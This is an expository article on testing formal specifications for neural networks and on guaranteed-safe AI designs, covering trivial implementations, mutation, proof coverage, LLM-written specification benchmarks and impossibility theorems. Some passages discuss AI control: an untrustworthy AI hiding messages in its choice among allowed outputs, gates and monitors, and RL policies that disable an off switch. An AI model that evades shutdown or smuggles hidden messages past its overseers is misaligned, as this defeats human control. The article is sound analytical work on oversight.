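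Leaving the formula out of the reward does not solve the problem either. In a task where pressing a button disables the agent's off switch, 47 of 50 policies trained only to reach the goal pressed the button, and none of those trained on the formula did.

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can give a misleading answer about whether the clause influenced training. If some policy satisfies the original formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one, so it earns the highest possible reward under both. Any difference between the two trained policies may then only reflect which optimal policy each run found. A valid comparison needs objectives that conflict. When one objective required a visit to the activation square and the other prohibited it, every policy learned its own objective and the two groups behaved very differently.

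### Closing off the shortcut

Labelled data are the usual protection against suppressed detectors. For an image labelled "pedestrian", suppose the ordinary loss is −log p. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this loss pushes p up with a slope of about 1.1, while the rule's penalty p(1 − q) pushes it down with a slope of 0.8. The net effect is to raise p unless the rule's weight in the total loss exceeds about 1.4. With −log I as the penalty, the downward slope is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9, and p rises only if the weight is below about 0.4. With either penalty, the rule's push on p disappears as q approaches 1, so training can still end with both confidences high. Unlabelled images have no label loss to offset the rule's push, and in the digit experiments every 6 was unlabelled.

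A second option is to hold the antecedent fixed. The training program can treat p as a constant when computing the rule's slopes, which leaves only the slope of 0.9 in q. Or p can come from a separate detector that training no longer changes, like the specification networks of Xie and colleagues. In the digit task, the networks trained without the rule classified 67% to 73% of upside-down 6s as 9s. A frozen copy of one of them would have triggered the rule for most of the 6s, and the new network could then have satisfied the rule on those images only by outputting 6. As with specification networks, the rule would still not cover pedestrians that the fixed detector misses, and it would need a converse.

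In reinforcement learning, the formula itself can require the trigger. Adding F act to the frozen-lake formula excludes the route that avoids the activation square, so every successful run is a witness for the reset clause. Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer policies that exercise the clause and to add scenarios that force its trigger. Preferring such policies suits routine duties better than emergencies. A car that never has to brake hard satisfies its emergency rule vacuously, and training it to seek out emergencies would be a mistake. For hazards, it is better to start some training runs with the emergency already under way, so that the policy must respond to it but gets no reward for causing it.

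## How to test a specification before trusting it

A specification is much easier to correct before anyone has trained a network on it. The table lists six checks. Five need only the specification and some examples, and the other also needs a component that meets the specification, which can be a simple hand-written one.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Find an allowed output for every input | Requirements that contradict each other | Specifications that allow too much |
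| Count the realistic inputs that satisfy the precondition | Preconditions that never hold, or never hold in use | Weak postconditions |
| Try a battery of trivial implementations | Specifications that a useless component can meet | Useless components that nobody thought to try |
| Delete or strengthen each clause | Clauses that have no effect | Clauses that nobody wrote |
| Change a working component and repeat the proof | Behaviour that the specification leaves free | Faults unlike any of the changes |
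| Try outputs known to be right or wrong | Clauses that require the wrong thing | Mistakes in cases without an example |

The first check is whether the specification is feasible. If each admissible set is an interval, a solver can search for an input whose lower limit is above its upper limit. Otherwise, the simplest evidence of feasibility is a witness, a component that provably meets the specification. The line v = 7.5 + d/4 is a witness for the toy car's speed band. It also shows that a continuous function can meet the specification, which non-empty admissible sets alone do not guarantee.

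A solver can show that a precondition can hold by finding a single input that satisfies it, but that input may never occur in use. Checking the precondition against recorded data is a better test because the inputs come from actual use. Chaudhary and colleagues ran recorded decisions through the preconditions of some competition specifications and found that none of the decisions satisfied them.

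Deleting a clause shows whether it excludes anything. Without its lower limit, the speed band accepts constant speeds again, so the limit does exclude something. Deleting v ≥ 0 from the stopping condition changes nothing, because the network cannot set a negative speed. The test for vacuity is to strengthen a clause instead. Applied to a formula without a system, this test detects inherent vacuity.

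### The battery of trivial implementations

A test battery for a specification should contain at least four components: one that always returns the same output, one that always refuses or takes the safe fallback, one that copies its input, and a network trained on shuffled labels. If any of them meets the specification, a proof that the real component meets it is no evidence that the real component does its task.

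Components that return a constant, refuse every request, or copy their input each test for a different weakness. A component that always returns the same output can satisfy any feasible specification that constrains only the output. One that always refuses satisfies specifications that limit harm without requiring anything useful. One that copies its input is a useful test when the input and output have the same form. For example, a specification for a network that removes noise from photographs might require the output to be close to the noisy original, and a network that returned the photograph unchanged would pass.

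To shuffle labels, an engineer randomly reassigns the correct answers among the training examples and trains the usual network on the result. This network may respond strongly to its input, but it has learned nothing about the task, so it can expose a specification that requires a response without requiring the right one. The engineer has to check that the network memorised the shuffled answers. If it didn't, it will tend to predict something close to the average answer for every input, which only repeats the test with a constant. But if it did, its output may change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and it may fail a robustness requirement for that reason alone.

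One way to test a specification is to swap two of a good classifier's output labels on every input. The swap needs no training and leaves the classifier's robustness unchanged. If the altered classifier still passes, the specification doesn't determine which answer is correct.

A specification can reject every trivial implementation in the battery and still allow a nearly useless component, such as an ACAS Xu network that uses only the distance to the intruder. To catch such cases, engineers can extend the battery with networks trained without one or more of the inputs. A safety requirement may permit inaction on purpose, so a trivial implementation that passes is not always a reason to change the specification.

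### Changing the system instead of the specification

Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification*, argues that vacuity detection and coverage are in many ways the same check. Vacuity detection repeats the verification with an altered specification, while coverage repeats it with an altered system. If the proof still succeeds after an engineer changes some part of the system, the specification may not constrain that part.

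Engineers call the altered system a mutant. The controller v = 7.5 + d/4 meets all three of the toy car's specifications, so it can serve as the original. The table gives the results for four mutants.

| Change to the controller | Speed limit | Stopping condition | Speed band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives 2 m/s faster, up to 30 m/s | Still passes | Fails | Fails |
| Drives 2 m/s slower | Still passes | Still passes | Fails |
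| Treats every distance as 90 m | Still passes | Fails | Fails |
| Treats every distance as 10 m | Still passes | Still passes | Fails |

The speed limit detects none of the four changes. The stopping condition detects those that make the car too fast, and the speed band detects all four. The speed band would not detect a mutant that drives only 1 m/s slower, because the car's speed would never fall below 80% of the highest safe speed. Somebody has to decide whether a surviving mutant is a fault or an acceptable variant, and the choice of 80% already implies that this one is acceptable.

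Mutants that lack some of the original's behaviour need a different test. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, point out that removing behaviour can never break a rule that applies to every run, since the remaining runs all obeyed it before. They therefore check whether the mutant still satisfies the specification (falsity coverage) and, if it does, whether it now does so vacuously (vacuity coverage). In their example, a circuit must follow every grant to one user with a grant to another. A mutant that never grants the first user anything still satisfies this rule, but only vacuously, so only the vacuity check shows that the specification refers to the missing grant.

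For a neural network, the choice of mutation matters more than the number of mutants. Changing one weight slightly may barely affect the output, so the mutant can still satisfy any specification that allows small differences in output. Changes whose meaning an engineer can state are more informative, such as fixing one input at its average, swapping two outputs, or shifting every output by the same amount. Running a mutant on sample inputs will often reveal a violation, so only mutants that pass on those samples need to be checked with the verifier.

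### Coverage from a single proof

Mutation requires a new verification run for each change. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) get similar information from one proof. They use Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to the code and a solver checks the code against them.

To prove a goal, the verifier gives the solver all the known facts together with the negation of the goal. If no values can make all of these true at once, the goal holds. The solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that already contradict each other. Tomb and Joshi attach a label to each statement in the program and its specification, and the labels in the core show which ones the proof used. What a missing label means depends on the kind of statement:

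- If a goal is missing, the other facts contradict each other, and the proof is vacuous.
- If an assumption is missing, the proof does not need it.
- If a line of code is missing, either the specification doesn't constrain it or the program never reaches it.

In one example, a search function is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. The calling program passes it positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny uses this contradiction to prove that a list containing only 42 and 43 has an entry equal to 45. By default, Dafny accepts the program without a warning, but with coverage switched on it warns that the proof used contradictory assumptions.

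Another example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it searches. The program has no postcondition, so Dafny checks only that it never reads beyond the ends of the list. The core omits both the requirement that the list be sorted and the lines that return the answer. The proof needs neither, so a program that returned any other number would also pass.

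Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four code bases with nearly 23,000 proof goals in total, and it produced 707 warnings. Of these, 537 concerned assumptions or intermediate assertions that the proofs did not need. Another 31 came from deliberate proofs by contradiction, where the assumptions are meant to be contradictory. The most serious finding, which caused 69 warnings in one project, was that the background axioms Dafny adds to programs were inconsistent. Dafny's developers have since corrected this mistake. An older method, which tries to prove "false" at many points in a program, produced 2,897 warnings on a project where coverage analysis produced 78.

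The analysis increased total verification time by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few very hard goals. For the median goal, the change was between −4% and 6%. The analysis can also miss gaps because solvers do not guarantee the smallest possible core, so the core may include statements the proof does not need.

The same technique could work for neural networks if the verifier labelled the bounds on each input. If the core for an aircraft property omitted the bounds on the intruder's heading, the property would hold for every heading, including those its precondition excluded. Labels on individual neurons would be harder to interpret than labels on lines of code, because individual neurons are not designed to do particular jobs.

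### How much of the output range a specification allows

These checks give yes-or-no answers or lists of warnings. A simple number can supplement them, namely the average share of the output range that the specification allows:

average over inputs x of (size of S(x)) / (size of the whole output range).

A stricter specification allows a smaller share of the output range, which for the toy car is 0 to 30 m/s. The stopping condition allows speeds from 0 to √(10d). If all distances d from 10 to 90 metres are equally likely, √(10d) averages about 21.7 m/s, so the condition allows 21.7/30, or about 72%, of the range. The speed band allows only the top fifth of the speeds that the stopping condition allows, or about 14% of the range, and the speed limit allows the whole range.

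The share is also the probability that a random mutation survives. If someone picks a distance at random and replaces the controller's speed there with one drawn uniformly from 0 to 30 m/s, the new speed meets the stopping condition 72% of the time and falls within the speed band 14% of the time.

The result depends on which inputs are likely. The next table repeats the calculation for a car that meets obstacles only at short or only at long distances.

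| Specification | 10 to 90 m | 10 to 20 m | 80 to 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping condition | 72% | 41% | 97% |
| Speed band | 14% | 8% | 19% |

At long distances the stopping condition allows almost any speed the car can reach, so a strictness figure means little without the distribution of inputs. The figure also depends on the output range. If the car could reach 60 m/s, the shares for the stopping condition and the speed band would halve, even though both would still allow the same speeds. For outputs that are arbitrary scores, as in ACAS Xu, it makes more sense to count the advisories that each property allows. The measure does not apply to multi-run properties, because they have no admissible sets.

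A specification can have a low share and still be bad. An output-only rule that the car must always drive at 8 to 10 m/s has a share of about 7%, half that of the speed band, yet any constant speed in that range meets it. The share can be zero for an infeasible specification, and it is zero for the rule with the wrong sign, v = 30 − d/3.

That rule also passes the other checks on the formula, and every mutant of a controller that follows it fails. Examples show that the rule is wrong, because at a distance of 10 metres it rejects a speed of 9 m/s and accepts nearly 27 m/s. The examples work because they come from a source other than the formula, in this case the physics of braking.

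### Specifications written by language models

Much of the recent evidence on weak specifications comes from research in which language models write specifications, programs and proofs. The programs are usually short functions in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. This research has produced several benchmarks meant to detect bad specifications automatically.

A specification can be so weak that a program returning a constant satisfies it. FVAPPS is a collection of 4,715 programming problems with specifications written by a language model. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one FVAPPS problem that asks for the lowest cost of winning every vote in an election. Its specification requires the answer to be at least zero, to stay below an upper bound, and to be zero in some special cases. A program that always returns 0 meets all of these requirements, so testing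 the specification against that one program would have exposed the problem.

In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) test specifications more carefully, using 189 problems that each have a reference specification. They call a model's postcondition sound if it allows only outputs that the reference allows, and complete if it allows all of them. For inputs that the reference covers, soundness makes the postcondition's admissible set a subset of the reference's, as in refinement. A postcondition that is too weak is unsound, and one that no output can satisfy is sound but incomplete, so a benchmark needs both conditions. The evaluator first tries to prove them and, if it can't, tests them on examples.

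The examples include wrong outputs. One problem asks for a list with the item at a given position removed. Counting from zero, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification must reject [1, 2, 4], which is too short; [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an item before the removed one; and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes an item after it. Each wrong output violates a different clause of the reference specification, so a specification that omits one of those clauses will accept a wrong output. The median problem has 5 positive and 12 negative tests.

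OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original evaluation, wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the problems in a single attempt. VeriSpecGen, a system introduced in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), later raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. It splits the problem description into small requirements and writes tests for each one, including wrong outputs that the specification must reject. When a test fails, the system traces it to its requirement and repairs only the corresponding clause. Once every test passes, a model tries to generate further cases that break the specification.

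This last step accounted for 5.6 points of the gain with Claude Opus 4.5. Tests without the division into requirements raised its score only to 73.8%, and they lowered a smaller model's score from 29.3% to 20.9%. The 86.6% score can include unproven specifications, because VERINA's evaluator also gives credit when the tests pass and it finds no proof. In these experiments, VeriSpecGen took the correct outputs for its tests from a program written by a language model, so the same misunderstanding could enter both the specification and the tests.

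CLEVER has a stricter criterion than VERINA, because a model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference written by people. In the original evaluation, models managed this for at most 3 of 161 problems. The stricter criterion is useful only if the references are right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI systems to audit the benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted them all. The team had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it.

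The checks in the first table should catch many of the errors. In 15 problems, the author wrote "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q", which usually makes the specification impossible to meet for any input where P is false. A feasibility check finds this. In 12 others, missing brackets changed the meaning. Sometimes this left a clause with no effect, which deleting or strengthening the clause would reveal. But in 21 references, the author misinterpreted the task, and only examples or a careful reading could reveal that.

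Proofs were a poor way to discover the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a program and a valid proof for 34 of the 81 flawed entries, a total that includes one problem with a faulty helper function. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose error probably weakened the specification, compared with 21 of the other 64. A weak specification is easier to meet, so proof attempts are especially unlikely to expose one. Sosso and colleagues also cite a separate study by Feng and colleagues that tested the references automatically on generated examples and flagged only 18 entries, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak.

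Even a proof of equivalence can be vacuous. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both. If no program can meet either, they count as equivalent however different their formulas are. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each one, which is the witness from the feasibility check.

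The researchers judged models' own specifications much more favourably than CLEVER's scoring does. Over three runs, Claude wrote at least one defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems, but proved equivalence to the reference for only 67. The 159 figure is less reliable than the 67 because it depends on the AI system's own verdicts, which the researchers inspected.

The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues (2025) supplies the specification and requires only a program and a proof, so a high score is not evidence that a model can write specifications. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) covers 420 methods from 121 real Python and Java projects, and tests whether postconditions are correct and complete. According to the paper, completeness is hard to score because many equivalent postconditions can express the same behaviour.

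All of this evidence concerns conventional programs, so none of the rates measure how often a language model or a person would write a good specification for a neural network. Most of the benchmark problems are small functions, and a reader can work out the right answer from the description. For many of them, a reference program can also compute the answer, whereas engineers usually train a network because they have no such program.

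Specifications for networks probably suffer from the same logical mistakes as specifications for ordinary programs, since they have the same "if P then Q" form and the people writing them can misplace a bracket just as easily. The method of testing a specification on right and wrong outputs probably carries over too, with labelled data in place of a reference program. Suppose a specification requires a car's camera network to report a pedestrian whenever a separate detector finds one. An engineer can take labelled photographs of pedestrians, pair each with the wrong report, "no pedestrian", and count how many pairs the specification rejects. If the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians, the specification will accept 30% of the wrong reports.

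## Specifications in guaranteed-safe AI designs

An engineer can test a camera network's specification on labelled photographs because the network has one narrow task. Some researchers want proofs about much more capable AI systems, which might design molecules or manage a power grid. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a common framework for such proofs. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it never causes a certain harm or an upper limit on the probability that it does. They argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss a failure that users or attackers find later.

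### Three components

A guaranteed-safe AI design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct.

In the formal definition, a policy π chooses each action based on the observations and actions so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state, because the modeller may not know which distribution is correct. The specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and world model a value from 0 to 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range.

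This definition allows vacuous guarantees. If ψ is 1 for every policy, every system passes. The definition also allows the world model's set of distributions to be empty. If a model of the toy car returns an empty set whenever the car accelerates, a verifier that checks every possible consequence of accelerating has nothing to check, and it can prove that accelerating never causes a crash. Dalrymple and colleagues add informally that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and that the model should cover every relevant effect. These conditions exclude both cases, but people have to judge whether a system meets them.

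### From outputs to outcomes

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only specifications that relate inputs to outputs. Safety often depends on what happens after the output. For example, whether a chatbot's advice about a medicine harms someone depends on who reads it, what else they take and whether they follow it, and none of this is in the text of the conversation. A specification could instead forbid the chatbot to give advice that it believes to be harmful. This avoids the need to predict outcomes but requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

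The toy car's stopping condition, v² ≤ 10d, relies on a small world model, even though it mentions only the input and the output. An engineer worked out the model's consequences for a collision by hand and put the result into the formula, where the 10 is twice the assumed braking rate of 5 m/s². If the real brakes are weaker, the proof remains valid but the car can still hit the obstacle.

Stating the outcome directly can also make it easier to require useful behaviour. Suppose the car must get from 90 metres to 10 metres from the obstacle within 5 seconds, and must be able to stop in time at every moment. The journey time is the integral of 1/v(d) over those distances, which is 4 seconds at the highest safe speed, √(10d), and 5 seconds at 80% of that speed. Every car that stays between these two speeds therefore arrives in time. The fastest safe constant speed, 10 m/s, takes 8 seconds, so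 no constant speed meets both requirements.

This input–outcome specification is more permissive than the speed band. A car could start at 22 m/s, below the band's minimum of 24, hold that speed until it is about 48 metres from the obstacle, and then follow the highest safe speed. It would arrive after 4.3 seconds, within the 5-second limit. The author still has to justify a number, but passengers can judge a 5-second limit more easily than a minimum of 80% at every distance. But the verifier also needs a model of how the distance changes as the car moves, which includes assuming that the obstacle stays still.

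### Safety levels and useless systems

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it were successfully produced. Level 0 has no specification. At level 1 human judges assess the system, and at level 2 a black-box AI interprets a specification in ordinary language, so neither level gives a verifier a formula. The table covers the remaining levels, but its last column is not part of their ranking.

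| Level | Specification | How a useless system could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | By doing nothing, if the properties only prohibit harm |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | As at level 3, or because a network never recognises its concept |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | By using a gap that no single part reveals |
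| 6 | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety | By doing nothing, if safety means only the absence of harm |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in every context | It could not, if the specification were really complete |

Only the highest level therefore protects against inaction, and nobody expects to reach it soon. One of the paper's examples of a desirable property is that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. A system that never acts has this property, unless the definition of harm includes harm by omission. The paper also discusses "conservative" requirements, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as giving the AI no incentive to influence the outside world. Doing nothing meets these more easily than almost any other requirement.

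The paper uses nucleic-acid screening as an example. Laboratories order synthetic DNA and RNA, and some sequences could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxin. The specification requires the system to reject such sequences and to accept those with potential benefits for human health, so a system that rejects everything or accepts everything violates it.

Some sequences fall under both requirements. A gene from a virus might help one customer make a vaccine and another make a weapon. The system then has to accept and reject the same order, which makes the specification infeasible. Giving rejection priority could resolve the conflict, but a system that has to reject whatever it cannot prove harmless will reject nearly every order if it can prove almost nothing harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the AI in this example as an agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk stays below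 a conservative bound. That check covers only the risk, so somebody would also have to measure how many useful sequences the system accepts.

### What a cautious model costs

A proof can hold in reality even if the world model is not exact, as long as the model includes everything that could really happen. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, and whatever a verifier proves for all the behaviours in the model is also true of the real ones. The drawback is that the system must also be safe in modelled situations that never occur.

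Suppose an engineer knows only that the toy car can brake at a m/s² or more. The car must be able to stop even at the weakest rate in the model, so safety allows

v² ≤ 2ad.

The speed band's lower limit, 0.8√(10d), requires v² ≥ 6.4d. This is compatible with v² ≤ 2ad only if 2a is at least 6.4, so the two-sided specification is feasible only for a ≥ 3.2 m/s².

| Weakest braking in the model | Highest safe speed at 10 m | Highest safe speed at 90 m | Can the car also reach the lower limit (8 to 24 m/s)? |
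|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m/s | 30 m/s | Yes |
| 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s | 26.8 m/s | Yes |
| 3.2 m/s² | 8 m/s | 24 m/s | Only at exactly one speed for each distance |
| 2 m/s² | 6.3 m/s | 19 m/s | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A two-sided specification tests the world model as well as the component. If the world model allows for complete brake failure, only standing still is safe. A verifier will then prove the one-sided safety requirement for a parked car, and the result will not show that the model is at fault. With the lower limit added, no controller can meet the specification, and a feasibility check will trace the failure to the value of a.

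This works only if the lower limit does not come from the same model. A specification might require at least 80% of the maximum safe speed computed from the model. That requirement is feasible for every a, and it excludes constant speeds whenever a is above zero. But the proof would also succeed at a = 0.05, where the car would travel at only 2.4 to 3 m/s with the obstacle 90 metres away, and at a = 0, where it would stay parked.

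Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models. The top level has no model, so the specification must hold in every possible world. This suits some mathematical properties, such as two programs giving the same output for every input. It does not suit cars, because the possible worlds include one without friction. The paper therefore suggests combining levels within one system, for example by treating sensors strictly and using weaker models of social behaviour.

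People are particularly hard to model. The paper proposes nondeterminism, which means listing a person's possible actions without assigning them probabilities. If any pedestrian on the pavement might step out one metre in front of the toy car, the stopping condition becomes v² ≤ 10, and the car must pass every pedestrian at no more than 3.2 m/s (about 11 km/h). To let it go faster, the modeller must rule out some things a pedestrian could physically do, which makes the model more useful but means it may no longer be sound.

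### How long a guarantee lasts

A model may also be right most of the time and occasionally wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model also meets it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.37 after 1,000 steps and below 0.0001 after 10,000. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and 10,000 in about 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 0.99 over 10,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

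The bound can be far too pessimistic, since a modelling error need not cause an accident. A car that drives well below its highest safe speed will still stop in time if the brakes are slightly weaker than the model predicts. But the bound can also be too optimistic if someone estimates ε from ordinary operation. An AI that searches for the best plan according to the model may choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong, so errors would be more common on the plans it carries out than in the data used for the estimate.

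The paper suggests deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before letting it continue. Each proof then covers fewer steps, but ten runs of 1,000 steps contain as many chances for an error as one run of 10,000. Splitting up the deployment helps if someone finds the errors between runs and corrects the model. The paper also suggests a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and, when they disagree, hands control to a trusted backup. The backup matters because switching off a moving car's controller would itself be dangerous.

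The toy car's stopping condition can serve as the rule for such a handover. While v² ≤ 10d holds, full braking can still stop the car in time. A gate could therefore allow any speed that keeps the condition true until the next decision, and apply the brakes otherwise. If the model was right, the car would be safe whatever the network's output. But counting how often the gate intervenes would not measure usefulness, because the gate would constantly overrule a network that always output 30 m/s and never overrule one that kept the car parked.

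### Whether anyone can build it

The central disagreement about guaranteed-safe AI is whether anyone can build overapproximations that are sound and still let the system do something useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that anyone can. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also dismisses proofs about real numbers, because models actually run in floating point.

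The framework's supporters largely avoid this problem by leaving the network unverified. In their preferred design, the AI proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a gate lets the action through only if the proof is correct. The proof may be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

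A gate makes the specification more important, since it will pass anything the specification allows, whatever the AI's reason for proposing it. An untrustworthy AI could use its choice among the allowed outputs to send hidden messages. Supporters have therefore suggested that the AI also prove that its solution is the only one, leaving it only the choice to give that answer or decline. Where this is too strict, they would limit how much information the choice can carry. If the toy car's speeds are whole numbers, the stopping condition allows 31 speeds at 90 metres, enough to carry about 5 bits of information per decision. The speed band allows seven speeds, or 2.8 bits.

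A tight specification thus restricts a hostile component as well as a useless one. But a specification that allows only one answer can still be wrong, as was the rule with the wrong sign, v = 30 − d/3, which allowed exactly one speed at each distance. An AI that always declines would also still be harmless but useless.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that they are accurate enough for a guarantee.

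They also argue, more ambitiously, that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as the most worrying scenarios assume. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, while a sound model has to cover every plan that might work. The attacker's knowledge could also be encoded in a network's weights, where no auditor could inspect it.

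Other critics emphasise how little science can predict exactly. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life, and a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed data about the particular body. Supporters answer that a safety prediction must be sound but need not be exact. They suggest that one could show a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. That is a much smaller problem, though still beyond current methods. Supporters acknowledge that such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

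The argument over DNA synthesis arises partly because the two sides have different specifications in mind. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that synthesis machines should have to verify that their products are safe for humans. He estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One of the framework's authors has since explained that the idea was to print only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Checking a list needs no model of the human body, so this reply answers the objection. But a machine with an empty list would also meet this specification, by printing nothing, and a machine with a realistic list would refuse every new sequence until the board approved it. The paper's own screening example is harder because the system has to assess a sequence's risk itself.

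Supporters do not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open. They prefer domains with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Critics complain that supporters cite the dangers of general-purpose AI to explain why guarantees matter, then turn to closed domains to explain why guarantees are feasible. Supporters reply that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage from any AI, including unverified AI. That would be valuable, but the guarantee would cover the infrastructure rather than the AI.

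Past successes support the narrower claim better than the broader one. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to look for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proofs covered the program's internal behaviour. They did not establish that the rover would land safely, which would have required a model of the atmosphere, the parachute and the ground.

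Critics have also asked why a system with a guarantee would need a monitor. It needs one because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. The objection does show that "guaranteed" somewhat overstates a result that may stop applying during operation.

### Impossibility theorems and their premises

Some recent papers argue that guaranteed-safe AI is impossible in principle. Their theorems are about exact or complete verification, and none rules out a conservative specification that blocks some harmless behaviour.

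Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study an AI agent that can run programs on a general-purpose computer. They define danger by behaviour, so if a program is dangerous, every program that computes the same function is too. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can identify exactly the programs with a given non-trivial behaviour, so no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

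A guardrail that blocks every program, or allows only a fixed set of simple tools, satisfies half of this requirement. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how many useful programs a safe guardrail can allow. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the agent can pass the dangerous program to it as data. Many current agents have access to an interpreter.

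Every correct method of certifying agents as safe provably fails to certify some safe agent. The proof uses an agent that simulates the certification method on itself and turns dangerous if the method ever approves it. A correct method never approves it, so the agent stays safe. An engineer who wants a certificate can instead choose a design the method can handle.

Real agents have limited memory and running time, which makes the problem decidable if the class of dangerous programs is itself decidable, though solving it may still take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent remembers the last L values, each a whole number from 0 to B. A verifier that can only test the agent by running it needs at least (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 trials in the worst case. With ten possible values and a memory of ten, that is just over 10 billion. Even if the verifier can read the agent's description, the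 problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These results describe the worst case, and verifiers succeed on many neural networks even though verifying them is NP-hard.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Here x encodes an input, an output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem states that, for large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form

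P(x) and K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The conclusion does not follow, because a verifier needs to prove only P(x). The theorem's obstacle is proving K(x) > n, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be impossible for large n, whatever the policy. The toy car is a counterexample, because ordinary arithmetic settles whether v² ≤ 10d even when the distance has a million random digits, which makes the case extremely complex. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, much as in the gate design. That advice is sound, but it requires such proofs to exist, and by Hasan's own conclusion they do not for some complex cases.

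*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that no specification can completely capture harm. It treats true harm O as a random variable with entropy H(O), a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much the specification I reveals about O, and the paper claims that I(O; I) < H(O) whenever somebody outside the specification defines harm. The proof sketch assumes, but does not show, that O must contain information missing from I because O is external. If the only harm is a collision, for example, people outside the system can define it and a specification can still capture it exactly. The conclusion is more plausible for contested ideas of harm, but the sketch does not prove it for those either.

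Safety also does not require complete capture. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, with lower values meaning more danger. Suppose that 10% of situations are harmful. A specification that prohibits all of them, along with an equal number of harmless ones, has a ratio of about 0.57. One that prohibits nothing harmless but misses a tenth of the harmful situations has a ratio of about 0.83, so the less safe specification scores higher. A specification that prohibits everything lets no harm through but scores 0, so the ratio does not separate safety from usefulness.

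### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that tries to put the framework into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had a budget of £59 million and included a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says the 2024 version aimed to demonstrate economic benefits from frontier AI in business- and safety-critical domains.

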